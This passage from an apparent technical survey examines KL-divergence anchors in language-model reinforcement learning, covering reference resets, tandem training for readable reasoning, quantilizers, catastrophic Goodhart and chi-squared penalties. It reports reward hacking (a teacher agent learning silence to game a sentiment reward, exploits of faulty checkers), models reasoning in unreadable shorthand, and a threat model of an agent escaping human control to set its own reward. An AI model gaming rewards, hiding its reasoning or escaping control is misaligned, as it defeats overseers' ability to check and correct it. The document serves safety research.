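### Limiting the search or repairing the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object more broadly, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that keeping a policy near a reference can suppress valuable improvements and hides the question of which objective the policy should optimize. The penalty does not correct errors in the reward model.

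Their alternative assumes that the true rewards may differ from the proxy's by up to a set amount. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the gap between that policy and the best one for the same possible set of rewards. The worst case for a policy is an error on a response with a high proxy score that the policy rarely gives, so the algorithm adds a bonus for such responses. This keeps the policy from putting all its probability on the response with the highest proxy score. In their benchmark, the gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and 1.20 for PPO. The method still uses KL divergence to measure drift, which determines how much error to allow for.

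New human data can correct the reward model more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during optimization raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. They assume, without having tested it, that the coefficients stay the same in every round. Retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses but not the share of each gain that is lost to ordinary noise.

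The objection is right that an anchor doesn't fix a flawed reward, but it does protect against one and is easy to add. It needs only one frozen model and one extra number to tune, and developers don't have to know in advance how their reward is wrong. In the experiment with the easily fooled judge, accuracy was 55.5 percent with the KL penalty and 1.9 percent without it. When the reward was already reliable, the penalty made the smaller model do eight points worse. A developer who trusts the reward therefore has little reason to use the penalty, but a learned model of human preferences rarely deserves that much trust.

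The KL penalty doesn't prevent bad behavior that is common in human writing. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, a coding error reversed the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, regardless of the prompt. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run.

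## Reasoning models whose anchors are dropped or replaced during training

When the reward is a learned estimate of human preferences, a KL penalty limits how far a language model can exploit errors in that estimate. Many problems in mathematics and programming have answers that a program can check, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. Developers who train models on such problems often remove the penalty. Others keep it but periodically replace the anchor with a newer version of the policy, so the model can move away from human writing in stages.

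### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the language model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares the answer with the known solution, so training doesn't need a reward model. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

Many developers use GRPO, which compares several responses to the same problem. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores about 1.7 standard deviations above the average and each wrong one about 0.6 below it. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The original version of GRPO also penalizes KL divergence from a frozen reference policy.

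A policy can become perfectly accurate without moving far from its anchor. If the anchor solves a problem with probability p, the closest policy that always solves it drops the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the anchor is −log p, or 6.9 nats for a problem that the anchor solves once in a thousand tries. With a KL weight of λ = 0.001, which is common in this kind of training, the penalty is 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The optimal policy therefore solves the problem almost every time, even with the penalty.

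Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly scores the same, including one that always gives the same solution or reasons in a private code. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective no longer refers to the original model, so training may erase the model's other skills.

A weight of 0.001 also gives little protection against a faulty checker. Suppose the model can't solve a problem but has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a response the checker wrongly accepts. The optimal policy would use this exploit about 2 percent of the time at λ = 0.1, and almost always at λ = 0.001. Training may never sample such a rare response, but if it does, the penalty will do little to discourage it.

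### Why developers removed the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty suits preference training, which should adjust a model without changing it much. A model that learns to reason at length may have to change a lot, so the paper considers the penalty unnecessary there. This explains why the penalty might hinder training, but neither the argument nor DAPO's results show that a model is better off without it. The score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, rose from 30 to 50 percent, but the paper attributes each step of that improvement to other changes.

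Hu and Zhang's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty subtracted from the reward, with it added to the training loss, and without it. The model had the highest average score across three benchmarks when trained without the penalty. Its responses also grew longer, which usually accompanies better reasoning in this kind of training. The researchers add that the penalty slows training, uses computing power and gives developers another setting to tune.

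They also made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's limit on step size never took effect. Nothing in the objective kept the policy near its starting point. Yet their 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3 percent for the model it started from. Training without an anchor doesn't necessarily erase general knowledge, though a multiple-choice test doesn't measure changes in how a model writes.

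*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stronger effect. The researchers first trained a model with λ = 0.001, then continued with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero, so the policy was returning to its reference. The score on AIME 2024 then leveled off, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model. Skywork's code added the penalty to the loss in the form that in effect applies the forward KL, so a reverse KL penalty might have behaved differently.

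It is surprising that such a small weight matters, since it barely changes the optimum. One likely reason is that the responses are long. If a 10,000-token response differs from the anchor by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.1 at λ = 0.001. Much of that penalty could come from changes in wording that don't affect the answer.

The way GRPO scores responses may also contribute. If all the responses to a problem are correct, they all have the average reward, so the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. *DAPO* reports that this happens on more problems as training continues. On those problems, only a penalty in the loss still changes the policy, and it pulls the policy back toward the anchor.

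*Olmo 3* (2025) removes the penalty, citing common practice as one reason, and reports that this allowed less restricted updates without causing over-optimization or instability. *GLM-4.5* (2025) also omits the penalty from its reasoning stage. It does not discuss the choice, but notes that rewards for reasoning tasks are highly precise.

GLM-4.5's developers later ran a separate stage of reinforcement learning to reduce language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. These problems often appeared in less than 1 percent of outputs, so they rarely came up in ordinary training. The developers collected prompts especially likely to trigger these problems and penalized the model when they occurred. This method requires developers to identify each kind of strange output first, whereas an anchor discourages many kinds at once.

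### Evidence for keeping it

Not all results support dropping the penalty. In *Tulu 3* (2024), lowering the penalty let the model move farther from its starting point, which usually lowered its average score. In one experiment, though, the model that moved farthest did best. The survey of DeepSeek reproductions also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and whose models improved substantially.

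Over-optimization can occur even when answers are checkable. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent on the easiest problems and fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent on the hardest. The changes are small, but they suggest a model can raise its reward by concentrating on problems it already solves.

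Training can also reduce a model to a few kinds of solution. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes preventing this by keeping a penalty for diverging from the original model. One version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two. This divergence may help preserve variety, but it can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which keeps the maximum penalty for an exploit low.

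Developers were still making different choices about the penalty in 2026, sometimes for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because two graphics processors didn't have enough memory to hold both the policy and a reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when the reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO without a penalty collapsed and its errors increased during training. The penalty in that paper kept the policy close to the one that had generated the latest batch, which stabilized each update but didn't tie the policy to human behavior.

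### Replacing the anchor with the current policy

A reference reset replaces the anchor with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) retained the KL penalty because the penalty kept the model's outputs more varied than DAPO's changes did. But as training continued, the penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank. The researchers therefore periodically reset the anchor and cleared the optimizer's running averages of past updates.

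*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the same technique in Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL). Training with a fixed anchor tends to stall after a few hundred steps, so ProRL resets the anchor when the reward stops improving. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset it at fixed intervals, usually every 200 steps.

After the first reset, the penalty still limits how far the model moves before the next reset, but it no longer measures distance from the original model.

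### How small steps add up

The exact solution of the anchored objective shows how far a series of resets can take a policy. Call the original anchor π₀, and suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. Then round k gives:

πₖ(a) is proportional to πₖ₋₁(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

Substituting the same formula for πₖ₋₁, and repeating this back to the original anchor, gives the policy after K rounds:

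π_K(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(K · u(a)/λ)

This is the optimum for a single round with strength λ/K. Ten rounds at λ = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1.

In the earlier example, the anchor gave three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1. With λ = 1 and a reset after every round, the policy changes as follows:

| Round | KL from the latest anchor (nats) | KL from the original anchor (nats) | Probability of action 3 |
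|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3.58 | 83% |

No round moves the policy more than 0.05 nats from its current anchor, and the ten steps add up to less than 0.4 nats. Yet the final policy is 3.58 nats from the original anchor, because the KL divergence between two policies can be larger than the sum of the divergences over the steps between them. A developer who tracks only the divergence from the latest anchor would see small, steady numbers even as the policy came to usually choose an action that people almost never take.

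Resets also weaken the protection against exploits. If we add the one-in-a-billion exploit from the same example, the policy uses it 0.2 percent of the time after ten rounds and 98 percent of the time after twenty. An anchor that is a moving average of the policy's past parameters would allow the same kind of drift.

Preference training in several rounds can be safer if developers collect new human judgments and fit a new reward model each round. The exponent then contains the sum of the rewards from all the rounds, so a mistake in only one reward model counts once, though a mistake they all share still builds up. If just one of twenty reward models overrated the exploit and the others gave it no reward, its probability after twenty rounds would still be negligible.

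### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

If resets only weakened the penalty, developers could get the same result by keeping the original anchor and choosing a smaller λ. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the gold model scored each system's summaries higher than the reference summaries. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models, and TR-DPO is DPO with reference resets.

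| Model | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets helped greatly in three of the four cases. The researchers had tuned the strength of the fixed penalty, but for the smaller Pythia model, no strength they tried matched resets. They also tried keeping the first anchor and dividing λ by the current round number, which has the same optimum as resetting the anchor every round. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

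The derivation describes only the optimum, and the two methods take different paths toward it. In one comparison, a run with resets at λ = 0.3 and a run with a fixed anchor at λ = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the flat regions that gradient regularization also steers policies toward. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, further training shrinks the gradient and brings the policy to a region where the proxy agrees better with the gold model. The next reset moves the anchor there, so the penalty keeps the policy nearby. Fading out the penalty toward the first anchor gives the policy more freedom but doesn't hold it near that region.

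Measurements of the gradient and of the proxy's accuracy during training support this explanation. But the benefit is less consistent than the table suggests. In instruction-following experiments with three sizes of Qwen model, resets beat a fixed anchor for only one size (17.4 percent against 16.9) and did worse for the other two (27.1 against 27.6, and 49.2 against 52.8). Resets also made little difference to DPO. The researchers suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

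These experiments measured response quality, not resemblance to human writing. A reset can move a policy to a region where its reward is more accurate while erasing the record of how the policy originally wrote.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

A reward for the final answer doesn't require readable reasoning. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, and its reasoning sometimes switched languages unprompted and became harder to read. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites this alongside newer cases. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used an algebraic shorthand of its own to plan its moves in the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

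Missing penalties don't explain all of this. Hu and colleagues list DeepSeek's model among those trained with KL regularization, so at least one form of the penalty failed to prevent language mixing. A shorthand may also help a model reason. Jiao and colleagues mention studies that attribute part of the improvement in reasoning to the tokens where the trained model departs most from the original. A penalty strong enough to suppress every departure could therefore remove some of the improvement.

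Even without a penalty, the policy may not drift far. *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to reach a solution close to the starting policy. For example, suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30 percent of the time and by a rare method 1 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. Fitting the model to only its correct responses would make it use the common method 97 percent of the time and move it 1.2 nats from the original policy. Fitting it to someone else's solutions that always use the rare method would move it 4.6 nats for the same accuracy.

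This tendency makes removing the penalty less risky than one would expect from the objective alone. But if the task is hard, even the nearest solution can be far from the original model, and small changes can accumulate over long training. The tendency also doesn't favor readable reasoning over unreadable reasoning that is equally close to the original model.

### Training with a frozen earlier self

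Jiao and colleagues tried to preserve readability by making the model share its work with a weaker partner. They began with two identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model that follows instructions. One copy, the senior, learns during training, while the other, the junior, stays frozen. The two copies write each solution together:

1. At the start of every new word, a virtual coin flip decides which copy writes it. Both copies see everything written so far.
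2. A program checks the final answer and gives the whole solution a reward of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO updates the senior, using only the tokens that the senior wrote.

If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the pair is more likely to fail. The researchers chose to switch models at word boundaries because a senior could keep control of longer units, such as sentences, by not ending them. Switching at every token would break words apart.

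They then tested the models on four sets of competition math problems. The solo score is the share of problems the senior solved at least once in four attempts. For the handoff score, the senior and junior took turns writing one reasoning step each. "Surprise" is the junior's average negative log-likelihood per token on the senior's reasoning, so a lower number means the junior predicts the reasoning better.

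| Training method | Solo score | Handoff score | Share of solo score kept | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, λ = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

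Under handoffs, tandem training kept 99.8 percent of the solo score, while ordinary GRPO kept 94.3 percent. The two models' solo scores were statistically indistinguishable. The tandem-trained model's lead in the handoff score looks modest given standard errors of about 2 points, but it held on all four problem sets, and both models faced the same problems.

The KL penalty used the same frozen junior as its anchor and gave a worse trade-off. At λ = 0.001, it made almost no difference. At λ = 0.1, the senior became more predictable, but its solo score fell by over 5 points. It kept 98 percent of that lower score under handoffs, but its handoff score was still the lowest in the table.

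The penalty discourages every departure from the junior's probabilities, even those that wouldn't confuse the junior, while tandem training discourages departures only when they make the pair fail. Carroll and colleagues similarly used a human clone in Overcooked as a partner rather than as a policy to stay close to.

Training with the junior also changed the senior's style. Ordinary GRPO made the model overuse headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, whereas tandem training encouraged phrases that connect one step to the next. The tandem-trained senior's token choices were 37 percent closer to the junior's, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

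The surprise score is an imperfect measure of readability. It equals the KL divergence from the junior plus the senior's own entropy, so a model can lower it just by becoming more repetitive. When Jiao and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the text's surprise score under the senior itself, the advantage of tandem training grew. The junior is still a small language model, and it may easily predict text that a person would find confusing.

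Similarly, a good score on the handoff test doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior. The senior may have corrected the junior's mistakes, or the junior may have solved part of the problem independently. A senior trained with a single partner might learn to depend on that partner's quirks, as BRBot did in Diplomacy.

Jiao and colleagues suggest training with a variety of juniors, including some that match particular levels of human skill. Tandem training began in chess, where Maia can imitate players at a chosen rating. General reasoning in language has no comparably well-calibrated model of people at different skill levels, so researchers can't yet train a senior this way to work with people at a particular level.

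## Why closeness to a human imitator does not guarantee safety

The safety argument for anchoring is that if people would almost never do something, an agent that stays close to their behavior will almost never do it either. This holds under some limits on distance from human behavior, but it can fail under a KL limit around a learned imitator.

### What closeness does guarantee

The quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a strong guarantee. It ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of human behavior. With q = 0.1, it picks from the highest-scoring tenth of what people do, choosing each action in proportion to how often people take it.

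Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to 1 makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, or ten times if q is a tenth. So for any cost that can't be negative, including costs nobody thought to measure, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of imitating people. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected costs in this way.

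A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, so a huge score gives an action no advantage beyond its rank. In the earlier example, the anchored policy used a one-in-a-billion exploit 98 percent of the time at λ = 0.05. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would use it at most once in 100 million tries.

The guarantee limits risk only relative to what people do. If people cause some accident 1 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause it every time. The increases in probability also multiply over repeated decisions. At q = 0.1, each choice can make an action 10 times as likely as it is for people, so ten separate choices can make one particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

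A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose an event has probability p under the anchor and x under the optimized policy, and the policy's KL divergence from the anchor over the whole episode is at most b nats. If we ignore everything about an episode except whether the event happened, the divergence can only fall, so:

x · log(x/p) + (1 − x) · log[(1 − x)/(1 − p)] ≤ b

The left side is x · log(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is at most log 2. Therefore:

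x ≤ (b + log 2) / log(1/p)

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves the same bound in bits. For an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the anchor and a budget of 10 nats, the bound is 10.69/20.72, or about 52 percent. A policy can reach this bound almost exactly, because making the event happen 52 percent of the time and otherwise behaving like the anchor gives a divergence of 10 nats.

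This is a poor safety guarantee because the cap depends on the logarithm of the anchor's probability. Making the event a thousand times rarer lowers the cap only to 39 percent. To keep the cap under 1 percent with a budget of 10 nats, the anchor's probability would have to be below 1 in 10⁴⁶⁴. A smaller budget helps more, but even 0.01 nats can raise a one-in-a-billion event to about 1 in 1,250.

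### An imitator is not the person it imitates

These bounds compare the policy with its anchor, which is only a model of human behavior. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the model differs from how people actually behave.

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the clone presses it 1 percent of the time. Cloning minimizes the KL divergence from the person to the clone, which is only 0.01 nats here, so the clone looks excellent. But a policy that copies the clone exactly has a divergence of 0 nats to the clone and an infinite divergence to the person. A policy that presses the button 90 percent of the time has a divergence of 3.8 nats to the clone. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy and a person can both be close to the same clone and still be far from each other.

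A careful imitator will often give some probability to actions that the person would never take. When a situation is unfamiliar and the person's action is uncertain, spreading probability over many actions is sensible for prediction, but an optimizer can find the ones the person would never take and make them common.

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction. It assigns a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ to every n-bit computer program that might be producing the person's actions. The imitator observes the person for some time, and then an optimizer with a KL budget takes over.

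Let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E happens, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator for the rest of its life. That divergence depends on Δ, the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a constant for the code that searches for good actions. The proof works as follows:

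1. Take any program that predicts the person. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and maximizes reward afterwards. It is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
2. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights.
3. This is true of every program the imitator considers. When E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that start maximizing reward.
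4. The imitator's probability for any later sequence of actions is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the maximizing policy's. The KL divergence is at most Δ · log 2 nats, however long the sequence is.

(The paper divides by log 2 where its proof supports multiplying, so the published bound is correct but about twice as loose as it needs to be.)

The theorem doesn't show that this divergence is small. Even a compact search program might take thousands of bits. But the divergence is fixed, while a per-token limit allows more total divergence as the agent writes more. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes a million tokens is allowed 10,000 nats in total, enough for a program of about 1,800 bytes. The agent can also imitate people without diverging until E happens, which leaves the whole allowance for afterwards.

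### Why more data barely help

The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data help only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

One reason is that reaching a given time step is an unprecedented event. Some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so there is always an unprecedented event ahead that is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

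The theorem concerns reward, and inferring danger from high reward requires a further assumption. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get near-maximal reward only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If safe behavior could earn nearly as much, a policy that earns near-maximal reward would not have to be dangerous.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines. A small sentiment model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the anchor.

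The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for a whole episode of 256 tokens. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but they discarded one of the four because it learned much less than the others.

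The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the imitator, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. A limit of 10 nats was too small for it to make that switch or stay silent reliably, but it used most of the allowed divergence trying.

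Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more empty turns, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. The policy in the theorem's proof also incurs most of its divergence once, when it switches to a simple behavior. When the researchers doubled the episode length without raising the limit on total divergence, silence remained about as common with a limit of 10 nats and became more common with a limit of 20, even though the divergence per token had halved.

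GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 percent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent. It rated the 10-nat agent's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 82.3 percent.

Ten nats of KL divergence are enough to turn a one-in-22,000 behavior into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was farther from people than from Mixtral. This is an educated guess, because they didn't count such conversations.

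The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues concede that they did not test the claim that near-maximal reward makes a policy simple. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it maximizes positive sentiment. Much of the result also came from a flaw in the reward, which gave silence half the maximum score.

Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian reasoner. Cohen and colleagues reply that if an extremely careful and open-minded predictor has this problem, we should expect trouble as real imitators become more careful and open-minded. But real clones can instead be overconfident, as the robot clones were. The 2025 conference version of the paper still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Mixtral is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so its behavior is limited evidence about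 them.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even if the imitator models people perfectly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trace this failure to the size of the rarest reward errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the anchor, the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy can behave like the anchor nearly all the time but raise the probability of errors above t to 10/t:

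| Size of error, t | Probability under the anchor | Probability under the policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL from the anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001% | 15 | 0.0000004 |

If the policy seeks larger and larger errors in the proxy reward but does so less and less often, it can gain the same proxy reward with ever smaller divergence from the anchor. If it seeks these errors slightly more often than that, the gain grows without limit while the divergence still approaches zero. If the true reward V has no such extreme values, it barely changes, because the policy almost always does what the anchor would have done. Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed error and extend it to language models.

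A small divergence can't raise the average error much if the error is light-tailed. For example, if the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise its average by only about 0.02.

If the error X is also independent of the true reward V, optimization works well. The factor exp(U/λ) in the anchored solution splits into exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ), so the policy's distribution of V is the same as if the designers had optimized V directly. Kwa and colleagues prove that V then grows without bound as λ falls, provided it has no upper limit.

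A heavy tail makes catastrophic failure possible but not inevitable, because many policies can earn a very high proxy reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed KL cap. Making rare errors more extreme adds no KL divergence, while improving ordinary answers does, so optimization under a cap can favor extreme errors at the expense of quality.

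### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The results on Llama text matter more because a real anchor generates text rather than random tokens.

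Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama's probability of generating it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

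This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart did not affect these two models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences. A bounded reward would also rule it out, but bounding can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to limit a loss once its reward had reached the lower bound.

Light tails alone don't prevent ordinary over-optimization, which Gao and colleagues found in their reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on the quality of the response. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, and the proxy makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average. If those errors are large enough, the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses, and true quality can't rise more than one standard deviation above average however hard we optimize. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit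 in their version of this example as 0, the average, but the calculation gives 1.) They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked so well.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix the anchor by making it underestimate how likely the person is to take each action. They use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. With the remaining probability, it queries the person for an action.

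Suppose one plausible model gives three actions probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 percent, and another gives them 50, 49 and 1 percent. The imitator takes the first action 50 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, never takes the third, and asks for help the remaining 20 percent of the time.

If the set of models includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. This rules out actions the person would never take, but not actions the person would almost never take. A limit of 10 nats still allows the policy to raise the probability of an action from one in a billion to 52 percent.

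Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. In 20 runs, no client quit over bad recommendations.

In general, the imitator's need for help may fade slowly. The proof shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so it could still have a 0.4 percent chance of asking after a million steps, and the total number of questions could be unlimited. When the plausible models disagree about everything, the imitator rules out every action, so an agent anchored to it must be allowed to do nothing.

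The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator for something as complex as language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

They also accept that any such anchor limits how far an agent can surpass people. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. The reader argued that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when the steps are unlike anything a person would do. Another replied that if we can extend our judgments of reward to a new situation, we can probably also extend our sense of normal behavior to it.

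### Penalties that grow faster than KL

Total variation distance can be a worse measure than KL. Moving 1 percent of the probability to an action that people never take adds as much to this distance as moving it to a common action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even with a perfect model of the person.

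The chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL about rare actions:

χ²(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) · π(a)/τ(a) − 1

The χ² divergence averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the anchor's, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If χ² is at most C, an event with probability p under the anchor has probability at most p + √(C · p · (1 − p)) under the policy.

The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of behavior. The first caps the increase in any action's probability at a factor of 100, the second caps χ² divergence at 99, and the third caps KL divergence at 4.6 nats.

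| Probability under the anchor | Highest probability, 100-fold cap | Highest probability, χ² cap | Highest probability, KL cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10% | 32% | 77% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 26% |

Under a χ² penalty, the best policy is π(a) = τ(a) · (u(a) − c)/(2λ), or zero where that is negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Reward therefore raises an action's probability linearly instead of exponentially. In the earlier example at λ = 0.05, the policy uses the one-in-a-billion exploit about once in 55 million tries. λ would have to fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the policy to use it 98 percent of the time.

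The χ² penalty also closes the heavy-tail loophole in the example above. As the errors grow from a thousand to a billion, the KL divergence falls toward zero, but χ² rises from about 100,000 to 100 billion.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training on a fixed set of human preferences. DPO compares responses by the logarithm of π/τ. The paper's method, χPO, adds π/τ itself to that logarithm, which requires changing one line of code.

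Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of preference data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. For DPO, the requirement can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. If no good policy has adequate coverage, χPO still ends up at most slightly worse than the anchor. The proof assumes, as reward-model training usually does, that a reward difference determines the probability of each human choice. For more general preferences, they show that no method can offer the same guarantee.

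### Penalizing where an agent ends up

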